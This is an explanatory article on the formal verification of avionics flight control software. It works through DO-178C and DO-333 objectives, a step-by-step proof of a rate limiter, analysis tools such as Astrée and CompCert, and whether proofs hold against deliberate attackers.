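# Formal verification of flight software, and whether its guarantees hold against attackers

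## What does it mean to prove flight software correct, and what do aviation rules require?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input and every internal state that the model allows. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), work on it began in the 1960s, and since 2001 it has moved from research into the Airbus teams that write avionics (aircraft electronics) software. Aviation authorities now accept proofs as certification evidence alongside tests and reviews. Aviation engineers adopted these methods to deal with unintended errors and breakdowns, and it is less settled whether the guarantees also hold against someone trying to make an aircraft misbehave.

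### What the software does

On an older airliner, mechanical linkages carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces, the hinged parts of the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot and these surfaces. On the Airbus models that Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the pilot moves a side-stick, and the flight control computers work out which surfaces must move and by how much, then send electrical signals to the actuators that move them. Sensors measure how the aircraft responds and send the measurements back to the computers. The software also adds its own orders to the pilot's, for example to prevent a stall or to limit the aircraft's speed and the load on its structure.

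An error in this software can therefore move the aircraft directly, so Airbus uses redundant computers. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which run different software. If their results differ significantly, the computer shuts off its outputs and a standby takes over. Pitch control on the A340-600 has four such computers, any one of which can fly the aircraft. The primary and secondary computers also differ in hardware and software, so a single design mistake is less likely to disable them all.

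### Why testing is not enough

A function that averages two sensor readings, each stored as a 32-bit whole number, can receive 2³² values for each reading and so 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Real flight control software has far more than two inputs, and its output also depends on what it received in earlier cycles, so a tester would have to try sequences of inputs, not just single ones.

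Statistical testing would take too long to show that life-critical flight software is reliable enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing n copies in parallel until r failures occur takes about 10¹⁰ × r/n hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with ten thousand, and one failure is too little data for a reliable estimate.

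An accident in 2008 shows what reviews and tests can miss. A Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explained what followed in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The flight control computers normally averaged the first two readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If either reading strayed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well unless one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, as happened on this flight. The computers pushed the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling, and at least 119 people suffered injuries. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed the pattern, which affected a flight path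 only once in over 28 million flight hours.

Whether a proof would have found the flaw depends on what the engineers had set out to prove. The ATSB traced the flaw to the algorithm's design, so a proof that the code matched the design would probably have succeeded despite the flaw. An attempt to prove that no single faulty unit can cause a pitch-down should have failed, and the failure would have led the engineers to the spikes.

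### The terms of a proof

Engineers prove a program correct against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For the averaging function, the specification might be that the result always lies between the smaller reading and the larger one. The obvious program, which adds the readings and halves the sum, does not meet this specification. A signed 32-bit number can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so the sum of two readings of 2 billion does not fit. On most processors the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program returns an average of about minus 147 million. This kind of overflow is a run-time error, a failure during execution, like a division by zero or an access outside an array.

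The usual remedy is an assumption, a condition on inputs, hardware or surroundings that the proof takes for granted. For a single function, this is called a precondition. If both readings are assumed to lie between minus 1 billion and 1 billion, their sum lies between minus 2 billion and 2 billion, so it always fits, and the proof is a line of arithmetic. But something else must now keep the readings in that range. If a sensor does this, the proof's guarantee is only as reliable as the engineers' knowledge of the sensor, which is why Moy and Ledinot insist that developers know, understand and justify every assumption.

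A proof also depends on a trusted base, the components that nobody has proved correct but that must work correctly for the proof to hold in reality. These typically include the processor and the proof tool. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, highlights the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, because a compiler bug can produce an executable for which a property proved on the source code no longer holds.

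The trusted base also includes memory. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its crew and lost about 100 feet before the autopilot corrected it. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and called for immediate software or hardware changes to the aircraft at risk. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, in *Single Event Upset*, put the number of those aircraft at around 6,000. It noted that no solar particle storm was in progress that day and considers a stray cosmic ray more likely. Either way, the probable cause is a bit that flipped in a flight control computer. An ordinary proof about the program could not have ruled this out, because it assumes that memory returns what the program stored.

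A sound analysis never misses a violation of the property it checks. Under DO-333, the aviation document on formal methods, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, as Brown, Delseny and colleagues explain in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, written while they were helping to draft DO-333. Sound tools can raise false alarms because they have to report a possible error whenever they cannot settle a question. An engineer must then find out whether the error is real.

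### Three families of methods

DO-333 sorts formal analyses into three families. In one of these, deductive proof, an engineer writes what must be true before a function runs and what must be true afterwards. A tool works backwards through the code to compute what must be true at the start for the second condition to hold at the end, and a theorem prover tries to show that the first condition guarantees this. In hard cases, a person has to guide the prover.

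Model checking is closer to an exhaustive search. The tool explores every behaviour of a model of the software, and if it finds a violation of the required property, it prints a counterexample showing how the violation happens. The model can have so many states that the search never finishes.

Abstract interpretation analyses a program automatically, using safe overestimates such as "between 0 and 40" in place of exact values, so that one analysis covers all inputs. The overestimates can include values that the real program never produces, so the method tends to raise false alarms unless developers tune the analyser to a particular kind of program.

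The families suit different jobs, and a project can combine them. In NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins applied all three to one example, a flight guidance system with two channels.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-333 is a supplement to the core document, DO-178C, and developers cannot use it by itself. The American standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European equivalent is ED-12C. DO-178C is not law, but *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the American regulator, the FAA, recognises it as one acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations, and allows others. A company that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective that applies to its software.

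The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's design assurance level, which comes from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The assessors ask how bad the consequences would be if a function failed, gave wrong results or acted when it should not. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists the severity categories and the failure rates that regulators use as a guide for the more serious ones. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives at Levels A to D.

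| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Guide rate for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew that can no longer cope | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

Rushby explains the figure of 10⁻⁹ by imagining 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions per aircraft. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than about once in 10⁹ flight hours.

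The objectives cover each stage of the software's development. Developers first derive the high-level requirements from the system requirements. The high-level requirements state what the software as a whole must do, such as, in Moy and Ledinot's example, that the program is never in a certain error state. Developers then produce the software architecture and the low-level requirements, which state what each function must compute, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Finally, they write the source code and produce from it the executable code that runs on the aircraft's computer.

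Reviewers check that each product of development complies with the one above it. They also trace each item upward and downward to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Requirements must be accurate, consistent, verifiable and compatible with the target computer, and reviewers check the source code for problems such as run-time errors. For the higher software levels, people independent of the development team must do some of this work.

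Testers run the executable code on cases derived from the high-level and low-level requirements, using normal inputs to check compliance and abnormal inputs to check robustness. Under DO-333, proof can replace some of these tests.

Testers must then show that they have tested enough by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. A gap in coverage can mean a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Rushby points out that coverage also helps show whether the requirements are detailed enough, because tests written from them can reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

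However, tests that achieve full coverage can still miss errors. The averaging function has no decisions, so a single test with the readings 4 and 6 achieves full coverage at every level without revealing the overflow. A robustness test with extreme readings would expose it, if someone thought to write one.

DO-178C does not set a failure rate for software. The rates in the table apply to failure conditions of the aircraft. Developers of Level A software do not have to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which Butler and Finelli calculated to be infeasible. Instead, they have to meet 71 objectives, most of them about how they specified, built and checked the program. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures.

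Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose an answer. Let p be the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all, and q the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight. The probability of n flights without failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as flights accumulate, so if reviews and testing support a p of 0.99, the chance that the software never fails is at least 99 per cent, whatever the size of the fleet. The three offered this as a theory to test and had no measured values of p, so it explains current practice more than it justifies it. Under this theory, a proof that covers the dangerous faults would help because it is a direct reason to raise p.

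### Accidents and attacks

In that formula, q refers to a flight picked at random, but an attacker does not pick at random. An accidental fault is a failure or unexpected input that nobody chose, such as a design error, a worn sensor or a bit flipped by radiation. Engineers can estimate how often such faults happen, and duplicate units help because independent units seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. An attacker looks for an input that does harm and sends it deliberately, as often as necessary and perhaps to every copy at once. The spikes that upset the A330 had done so once in 28 million flight hours, but someone who knew of the weakness and could alter the sensor data could have produced them on any flight. Traverse and colleagues remark that protections against faults are also valuable against attacks. A proof has a particular advantage because it covers every input within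 its assumptions, no matter who sent it. An attacker would most likely try to break an assumption or tamper with something in the trusted base, and how much of the guarantee is left depends on what the attacker can reach.

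## How is a flight control program proved, step by step?

A rate limiter, a typical small function in flight control software, stops a command from changing faster than the machinery can safely follow. The limiter below moves a control surface from its last position, `prev`, towards the commanded position, `cmd`, by at most 5 units per cycle. A unit might be a tenth of a degree. The engineers assume both inputs lie between −300 and 300.

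```c
int limit(int prev, int cmd) {
    int next;
    int diff = cmd - prev;
    if (diff > 5)        next = prev + 5;
    else if (diff < -5)  next = prev - 5;
    else                 next = cmd;
    return next;
}
```

### The contract

The engineers first write a contract, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition:

- Precondition: −300 ≤ prev ≤ 300 and −300 ≤ cmd ≤ 300
- Postcondition: −300 ≤ next ≤ 300 and −5 ≤ next − prev ≤ 5

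This contract keeps the surface within its limits, but it does not guarantee that the function is useful. A function that always returned `prev` would satisfy the contract but never move the surface. To rule that out, the engineers would add cases, for example that `next` equals `cmd` whenever `cmd` is within 5 units of `prev`.

*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes an Airbus language for contracts that consist of such cases. The proof tool also checks that the cases cover every possible input. One contract requires a driver function that reports on a data transfer to read the hardware's status register exactly once, then return "busy", "error" or "OK" depending on two bits of the value. A contract can therefore restrict what a function does to the hardware as well as what it returns.

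### Working backwards through the code

Caveat and its successor Frama-C, from the French research organisation CEA, are tools for deductive proof of C programs. They work backwards from a postcondition to compute the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the inputs that guarantees the postcondition.

Proving the limiter correct takes only two rules. For an assignment such as `next = prev + 5`, the tool replaces `next` with `prev + 5` in the condition that must hold afterwards. For an `if` statement, it handles each branch separately, and the result for a branch has to hold only when the program takes that branch.

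In the first branch, the replacement turns the postcondition into −300 ≤ prev + 5 ≤ 300 and −5 ≤ 5 ≤ 5. The second part is always true, and the first means that `prev` lies between −305 and 295. The program takes this branch only if `diff`, which equals cmd − prev, is more than 5. The condition on the inputs is therefore

cmd − prev > 5 ⟹ −305 ≤ prev ≤ 295

The contract's precondition guarantees this. It requires `prev` to be at least −300, and since `cmd` is at most 300 and exceeds `prev` by more than 5, `prev` must be below 295.

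The second branch is the mirror image:

cmd − prev < −5 ⟹ −295 ≤ prev ≤ 305

Here `prev` exceeds `cmd` by more than 5 and `cmd` is at least −300, so `prev` is above −295.

In the third branch `next` is simply `cmd`, which gives

−5 ≤ cmd − prev ≤ 5 ⟹ −300 ≤ cmd ≤ 300 and −5 ≤ cmd − prev ≤ 5

The limits on `cmd` come from the precondition, and the limits on the difference are the condition for taking the branch. This branch copies `cmd` to the output, so the result stays in range only because the precondition limits `cmd`, an assumption that an attacker might be able to break.

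The three implications together are the weakest precondition, and the contract's precondition implies all of them, so the function meets its contract. Overflow needs a separate check, which passes because cmd − prev lies between −600 and 600 and fits even in a 16-bit integer. The proof covers all 361,201 pairs of inputs. A computer could test them all in a moment, but the proof would stay the same length even if the range ran to millions.

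### Automatic provers

Real code produces far longer formulas, and engineers leave most of them to automatic provers. Frama-C passes its formulas to Alt-Ergo, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that satisfy the hypotheses and violate the conclusion. For the upper limit in the first branch, those values would have to satisfy cmd ≤ 300, cmd − prev ≥ 6 and prev ≥ 296. The last two add up to cmd ≥ 302, which contradicts the first, so no such values exist and the implication holds.

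*Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) describes how Caveat simplifies formulas with about 2,000 rewriting rules and then applies an automatic prover. A proof can fail because of an error in the code, a gap in the contract or a weakness in the prover, so Caveat shows the engineer the part it could not prove. It can also produce a condition on the inputs under which the property fails, which the engineer can use to construct a failing run.

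Whether the method is affordable depends largely on the share of proofs that need no human help. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) reports on CEA's work with Airbus to replace Caveat, which by then proved 96 per cent of its formulas automatically, with Frama-C. In the first trials in 2011, Frama-C proved less than half, in large part because SMT solvers can fail on a provable formula if it comes with too many irrelevant hypotheses. CEA built a simplifier to shrink the formulas before they reached the solver. On a set of Airbus test modules, the automatic success rate for the worst module rose from 35 per cent in 2012 to 90 per cent in 2016. For the remaining formulas, an engineer picks the proof steps by hand, and the tool replays them the next time.

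SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, works the same way. Programmers write contracts in the code, and tools turn them into formulas for automatic provers. Brahmi and colleagues did not consider SPARK because their avionics products contain no Ada.

These proofs cover one function at a time. If the function calls another, the tool replaces the called function with a stub that records what it receives and supplies results. This keeps the formulas small, but it can miss errors that arise when the programmer of the calling function has misunderstood what the called function does. Souyris and colleagues describe an extension that proves small groups of functions together to catch such errors. They did not attempt whole programs because too few of the proofs would have been automatic.

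### Loops

In an aircraft the limiter runs in a loop, and the `next` of each cycle becomes the `prev` of the following one. A tool cannot simply work backwards through a loop when the number of passes is unknown, so the engineer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts and that each pass preserves. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of passes.

The limiter's invariant is −300 ≤ prev ≤ 300. It holds at the start if the surface begins at 0, and the proof above shows that each cycle preserves it. The program therefore guarantees the assumption about `prev`, and only the assumption about `cmd` depends on the rest of the aircraft.

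An invariant must also be strong enough to prove the required property. The limiter preserves −1000 ≤ prev ≤ 1000 too, but that doesn't prove the surface stays within 300. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop, so Airbus engineers write invariants by hand, using a library of hundreds of examples. But Randimbivololona and colleagues note that most loops in avionics software are very simple, such as those that fill or search an array.

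### Computing the bounds automatically

Abstract interpretation needs neither a contract nor a handwritten invariant. Its simplest form, interval analysis, keeps one range for each variable. For the limiter, it starts with [−300, 300] for both inputs and obtains [−600, 600] for `diff`. In the first branch it narrows `diff` to [6, 600], but it leaves `prev` at [−300, 300] because it does not track that `diff` was computed from `prev`. Adding 5 to `prev` gives [−295, 305]. The second branch gives [−305, 295] in the same way, and the combined result is [−305, 305].

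The analysis is sound because every value the function can return lies in that range. But the range also contains values the function never returns, such as 303. If the return value must stay within 300, the tool raises a false alarm.

A more precise analysis, called polyhedra, keeps linear relations between variables. Its name comes from the fact that the set of points satisfying several linear inequalities is a polyhedron. The analysis records that `diff = cmd − prev`. In the first branch, `diff` is at least 6 and `cmd` is at most 300, so `prev` is at most 294 and `next` is at most 299.

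| Branch | `next` with intervals | `next` with polyhedra |
|---|---|---|
| diff > 5 | [−295, 305] | [−295, 299] |
| diff < −5 | [−305, 295] | [−299, 295] |
| otherwise | [−300, 300] | [−300, 300] |
| Combined | [−305, 305] | [−300, 300] |

The alarm disappears. The analysis also keeps next − prev between −5 and 5, which holds in all three branches.

Intervals are much less precise in a loop. The range [−305, 305] becomes the range of `prev` for the next cycle, which gives [−310, 310], then [−315, 315], and so on. To finish in reasonable time, the tool uses widening. When a bound keeps growing, the tool jumps to a larger value and checks whether the range is now stable. For the limiter, no finite range is stable under interval analysis, so the tool warns of an overflow that cannot happen.

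*Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2015) shows the same failure on a limiter from a real application. Its input lies in [−128, 128], and the permitted step varies between 0 and 16. Analysis with intervals finds no bound on the output, while analysis with polyhedra finds the exact one, [−128, 128]. But the computation polyhedra require can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Octagons are a compromise that takes less computation and keeps only limits on single variables and on sums and differences of two variables. With octagons, the analysis finds that the output stays within ±144, which is looser than the exact bound but enough to exclude an overflow.

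### How Astrée came to raise so few alarms

No analyser can be sound, always finish and avoid false alarms on every program, because the underlying question is undecidable. A group of French researchers therefore built Astrée, an analyser for run-time errors in C programs, to be precise on one kind of program. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) explains that if 5 per cent of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, engineers would need several person-years to dismiss them by hand.

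The chosen programs were control programs that tools generate from diagrams. Such a program sets its variables to starting values and then repeats one loop forever: it reads the sensors, computes, sends its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. It never requests memory while running, and it rarely uses pointers. But it can have tens of thousands of variables, and the analysis must account for all of them.

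The developers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to the step where the analysis had lost information, improved that step and ran the analysis again. One improvement often removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds.

Some alarms required new kinds of abstraction. A digital filter, which smooths a sensor signal, may compute each output from the two previous outputs and the latest inputs. If a tool encloses the possible pairs of successive outputs in a rectangle, each cycle of the filter turns the rectangle slightly and pushes its corners outside the original, so the tool has to keep enlarging it and never reaches a fixed bound. The tool can find a fixed bound by using an ellipse of the right shape instead. For one filter with inputs between −10 and 10, Bertrane and colleagues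 report that Astrée finds an ellipse showing that the output stays within about ±14.17.

Other variables drift through rounding. A program may divide a value by a constant and later multiply it by the same constant, which should change nothing but can add a tiny error each cycle. Astrée calculates a limit on the drift from the number of cycles. At 100 cycles a second for ten hours, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁷ per cycle, the value can grow by a factor of at most 1.43. The proof then holds only if the computer runs for no more than ten hours between restarts.

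The developers also had to limit computation time. The time for an octagon operation grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a single octagon over all of the roughly 128,300 variables in one 492,000-line program would take on the order of 10¹⁵ steps per operation. Astrée instead forms 12,950 small groups of variables that occur together in the code, averaging 3.4 variables each, which reduces the figure to a few million. It analysed this program in 13 hours and 21 minutes and raised two alarms. Analysing a program of 808,800 lines took about 50 hours and produced one alarm.

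Airbus engineers still have to adjust the tool for each program. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe a control program of about 200,000 lines that produced 467 alarms at first. They found that the analysis of one frequently used operation was multiplying the range of its input by 200 or more. The Astrée developers added an option to widen less often, and halving the number of widening steps reduced the alarms to 327. The engineers then worked through the remaining alarms in the same way. According to Bertrane and colleagues, Airbus users eventually reach zero false alarms on programs in the families that the developers adapted the tool for.

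The engineers cannot skip an alarm that looks harmless, because it may hide other errors. Suppose a program writes to position i of a four-element array, and i may be as large as 10. Astrée raises an alarm and then continues as if i had been in range, since nobody can predict what a program does after writing outside an array. The write might actually set another variable to zero, and a later division by that variable would fail without Astrée raising an alarm for it.

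Astrée's main assumptions are the input ranges its users supply. Bertrane and colleagues suggest that a safe choice is the full range of values the hardware register can hold, if the program is robust enough to pass the analysis with that range.

Finally, a program without run-time errors can still behave incorrectly. For example, a limiter that moved the surface the wrong way could pass Astrée without an alarm. Airbus therefore combines Astrée with Frama-C, which proves the contracts. Those proofs are easier if Frama-C assumes that arithmetic never overflows and that pointers are valid and do not overlap, and Astrée checks those assumptions on the whole program.

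### Rounding, time and memory

The limiter uses whole numbers, but most control software uses floating-point numbers, whose limited precision can invalidate a proof. If the limiter used 32-bit floating-point numbers and `prev` were 0.3, the computer would store it as about 0.30000001. Adding 5 and rounding gives about 5.30000019, so the surface would move by slightly more than 5 units and break the contract. A prover that treated the numbers as exact would not detect the violation.

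The error here is negligible, but rounding can also make a result completely wrong. In an example from Bertrane and colleagues, a program adds 10²¹ to a number near 10³⁸, subtracts 10²¹ from the same number, and then subtracts the second result from the first. The answer should be 2 × 10²¹, but the computer gives 0 because both results round to the same value.

Fluctuat, another tool based on abstract interpretation, computes a safe range for each result and a safe limit on how far the result can be from the exact value. It also shows which operations contribute most to the error. If the limit is small enough, the engineers can justify proving the contracts with exact numbers.

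Two further tools analyse the machine code, because the source code does not determine how long a program takes or how much memory it needs. The computation in each cycle has to finish before the next clock tick, perhaps 10 milliseconds later. One of the tools, aiT, computes an upper bound on each task's running time, called the worst-case execution time. How long instructions take depends on the hardware, so aiT includes a model of the processor and its memory controller. Souyris and colleagues point out that imprecision in this analysis leads to an overestimate, not a false alarm. If the hardware model is right, an engineer who relies on the bound may reserve more time than the task needs, but never too little.

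StackAnalyzer does the same for the stack, the area of memory where functions keep their temporary data. Airbus fixes the size of each task's stack when it builds the program, and a task that exceeded it would cause an exception in flight. If a program chooses which function to call while it is running, StackAnalyzer needs a list of the possible functions. In the process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, Astrée computes that list.

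### Checking the flight logic

Model checking can find errors in a design before any code exists. Clarke and Lerda's *Model Checking* traces the method to two research teams that developed it independently around 1981 for systems with finitely many states. It can check properties that involve time, such as that something never happens or that one event always follows another.

Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, in *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, illustrate it with a simplified air brake. The pilot's lever switches on an order to extend the brake or an order to retract it, and an order stays on until a sensor confirms that the brake has arrived. The two orders must never be on together. In temporal logic this is

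G ¬(extend ∧ retract)

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The engineers add one assumption, that the lever cannot be in both positions at once.

Each order is either on or off, so the model has four states. The four sensors, two on the lever and two on the brake, allow 16 combinations of inputs, and the assumption about the lever excludes four of them. The tool therefore has at most 4 × 12 = 48 steps to examine. It finds a violation after two cycles. The pilot moves the lever to extend the brake, then moves it to retract before the brake is fully out, so the retract order comes on while the extend order is still waiting for its sensor. Bochot and colleagues corrected the design, and the same check then succeeded. One way to correct it is to let each lever position cancel the opposite order.

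Real designs are much harder to check because every extra bit of memory can double the number of states, and a ten-bit counter can multiply it by 1,024. Bochot and colleagues also examined the ground spoilers of the A380, panels that reduce lift after landing and must not extend in flight. An early design had a flaw that simulations of the model missed and laboratory tests later revealed. The model checker found the same flaw and a second way of triggering it, through sequences of 50 to 160 cycles. Proving the corrected design took about 48 hours on a computer of the time, and the check finished only after the engineers added and proved some intermediate facts. This function contains little arithmetic, and the tool had failed in earlier experiments on designs with non-linear calculations, so model checking suits the logic of a flight control system better than its numerical parts.

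### From source code to machine code

The proofs of contracts and Astrée's analysis concern the C source code, so a compiler bug can make the compiled program behave differently from what was proved. Suppose the compiler translated the comparison `diff > 5` with an instruction for unsigned numbers. A difference of −10 would be read as 4,294,967,286, the comparison would be true, and the surface would move up instead of down. Tests on the real computer also check the compiler's work, so an engineer who replaces them with proofs needs another way to check it.

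CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof of its own. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote most of it in the proof assistant Coq and proved a theorem about it, known as semantic preservation. Let S be a source program and C the assembly code that CompCert produces from it. If the compilation succeeds and S never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, then

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)

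A behaviour is everything the program exchanges with the outside world, including reads and writes of hardware registers, and whether it stops or runs forever. The theorem uses ⊆ rather than = because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, and the compiler may pick any permitted one. Therefore, if every behaviour of the source program satisfies a requirement, every behaviour of the assembly code does too.

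CompCert translates a program in a series of small passes. For each pass, the proof matches the steps of the original program with steps of the translated program that have the same observable effects. Chaining these results gives the theorem for the whole translation.

The theorem guarantees nothing about a program that writes outside an array or divides by zero, since the C language does not define what happens then. Astrée can show that a program never does either, which the theorem requires. The theorem also does not cover running time or stack use, so engineers still need aiT and StackAnalyzer. Nor does it cover the assembler and linker, which turn the assembly code into the final executable and belong to the trusted base. Testers have found bugs in unproved parts of CompCert. For Level A software, DO-178C normally requires developers to trace the machine code back to the source, but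 Brahmi and colleagues write that CompCert makes this analysis unnecessary.

The alternative is translation validation. After each compilation, a separate program, the validator, tries to prove that the output is equivalent to its source. Developers can then keep a compiler that nobody has proved correct, because a wrong translation should fail the check. However, the validator may reject a correct translation if it cannot find the proof, and developers have to trust the validator unless someone proves it correct as well.

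## Which aircraft software has been proved, and what did the authorities accept?

Under DO-333, a company may replace a review, or some of the tests on the executable code, with a proof. Replacing a review is fairly simple, because DO-178C already accepts analysis for that purpose and the company only has to justify its method. Replacing a test is harder, because a proof leaves no structural coverage to measure. The proof of the rate limiter, for example, dealt with all 361,201 pairs of inputs without running any statements. The group that drafted DO-333 therefore wrote four objectives for finding the problems that coverage measurements reveal in other ways.

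### Four substitutes for structural coverage

To meet the first objective, the company must prove every requirement for all permitted inputs and justify each assumption behind the proof. For the limiter, someone has to show that `cmd` stays between −300 and 300, for instance by analysing the code that computes it. Airbus engineers verify every assumption they make for a proof, according to Moy and Ledinot. In Airbus's newer process, Astrée checks many preconditions against the ranges it computes for the whole program, though Brahmi and colleagues noted in 2018 that reviewers still had to confirm some by hand.

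The second objective is a complete set of requirements. They must give the required output for every input condition, and the required input conditions for every output. Suppose the limiter's contract has only two cases, one for a command within 5 units of `prev` and one for a command more than 5 units above it. The proof tool tries to show that every permitted input satisfies

−5 ≤ cmd − prev ≤ 5 or cmd − prev > 5

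It fails when, for example, `prev` = 0 and `cmd` = −6, and the engineer sees that the contract has no case for downward movement.

A contract can also apply to every input but leave the output open, as the limiter's original contract did, so Airbus engineers also check by hand that each contract fixes the value of every output in every case. Neither check can find a requirement that nobody thought of, such as a rule that the surface must hold still when a sensor fails. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot solve this general problem. Brown and colleagues write that a company that cannot show its requirements are complete has to go back to measuring structural coverage.

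The third objective concerns unintended data flow. Suppose a programmer left the line `trim = next;` in the limiter after an experiment, and another function uses `trim`. A proof about the returned value would still succeed, because the line does not affect that value. Airbus engineers therefore specify in the design which data each function may read and write. The proof tool works out the actual flows from the code, and the engineers compare them with the design.

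The fourth objective concerns extraneous code, meaning code that no requirement calls for. Deductive proof can miss such code when it can never run. Suppose the limiter had a branch that set `next` to 0 whenever `diff` exceeded 600. The precondition rules out such values of `diff`, so the branch's condition contradicts it, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof would therefore succeed without revealing the branch, whereas a coverage measurement would expose it. DO-333 requires developers to look for extraneous code by a review or an analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain that any formal tool practical enough to use would miss some extraneous code and so be unsound, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the source code for unreachable parts.

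This branch is unreachable only while the assumption about `cmd` holds. If `prev` were 0 and `cmd` were 900, the program would enter it. Someone who could break the assumption would therefore also reach code the proof treated as unreachable.

Joyce (2011), who had sat on the drafting group, doubted in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the tools of the time offered a practical way to rule out unintended functions. Joyce also warned that companies without a real substitute for coverage might have to do almost as much testing as before. Airbus's answer is that the objectives support one another. If the contracts fix every output and the code has no data flows beyond those in the design, code that can run cannot add extra behaviour, so the reviewer only has to find the code that cannot run. The argument seems logically sound to me, but it depends heavily on the manual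 check that the contracts are complete.

### Translating the requirements

A proof also needs requirements written in a formal language. Where engineers translate a requirement from ordinary language, DO-333 requires a review or analysis to show that the formal version is a conservative representation, meaning that anything true of the formal version is also true of the original.

Joyce illustrated the danger with a system that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. Input x turns the power on, y can also turn it on, and z turns it off. An engineer who leaves y out to simplify the model can prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false of the real system. A conservative model without y would have to allow the power to come on at any moment while it is off. Engineers could prove less with that model, but what they proved would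 be true of the real system. Joyce added that it was not entirely clear what evidence an authority would accept that a model is conservative.

Airbus avoids part of this problem by writing the low-level requirements as contracts from the start. The high-level requirements are still in ordinary language, so reviewers have to check by reading that the contracts match them.

### Qualifying the tools

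A faulty proof tool could report a proof that does not exist, so the authorities also want evidence about the tool. DO-178B distinguished development tools, such as code generators, which can put an error into the software, from verification tools, such as proof tools, which can only fail to find one. Souyris and colleagues explain that a company qualifies a verification tool by defining a set of representative cases and checking that the tool gives the expected result on each. Airbus qualified Caveat, aiT and StackAnalyzer this way. DO-178C later added a stricter category for verification tools whose results a company also uses to justify dropping other work.

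Confidence in a proof that covers every input therefore rests partly on ordinary tests of the tool that produced it. Joyce had asked what objective evidence of soundness a company should give an authority, and passed test cases are modest evidence. Even after the tool has qualified, the proof still depends on the tool being correct.

Qualification also holds only for a particular setting, which includes the tool's options, the operating system and the processor. According to Brahmi and colleagues, the number of combinations grew sharply in the older Airbus process, and some projects had to keep obsolete computers running because nobody had qualified the tools on newer ones. In the newer process, a management program detects settings that lack a qualification and runs the necessary tests automatically.

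Outside Airbus there was little experience to draw on. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal tools had rarely been qualified, even though DO-330, the companion document on tools, sets out how to do it. Encouraged by the FAA, NASA commissioned studies between 2014 and 2016 to find out whether qualification was feasible. No aircraft depended on the results. In one study, presented in NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC*, Rockwell Collins simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2.

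### Showing that the proof holds for the executable

DO-333 adds an objective called property preservation, which requires the company to show that the properties it proved about the source code also hold for the executable. The company can examine either the compiler or its output. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that companies rarely qualified a compiler, because of the effort involved. For its unit proofs, Airbus instead analysed the object code, including the effects of the compiler's options.

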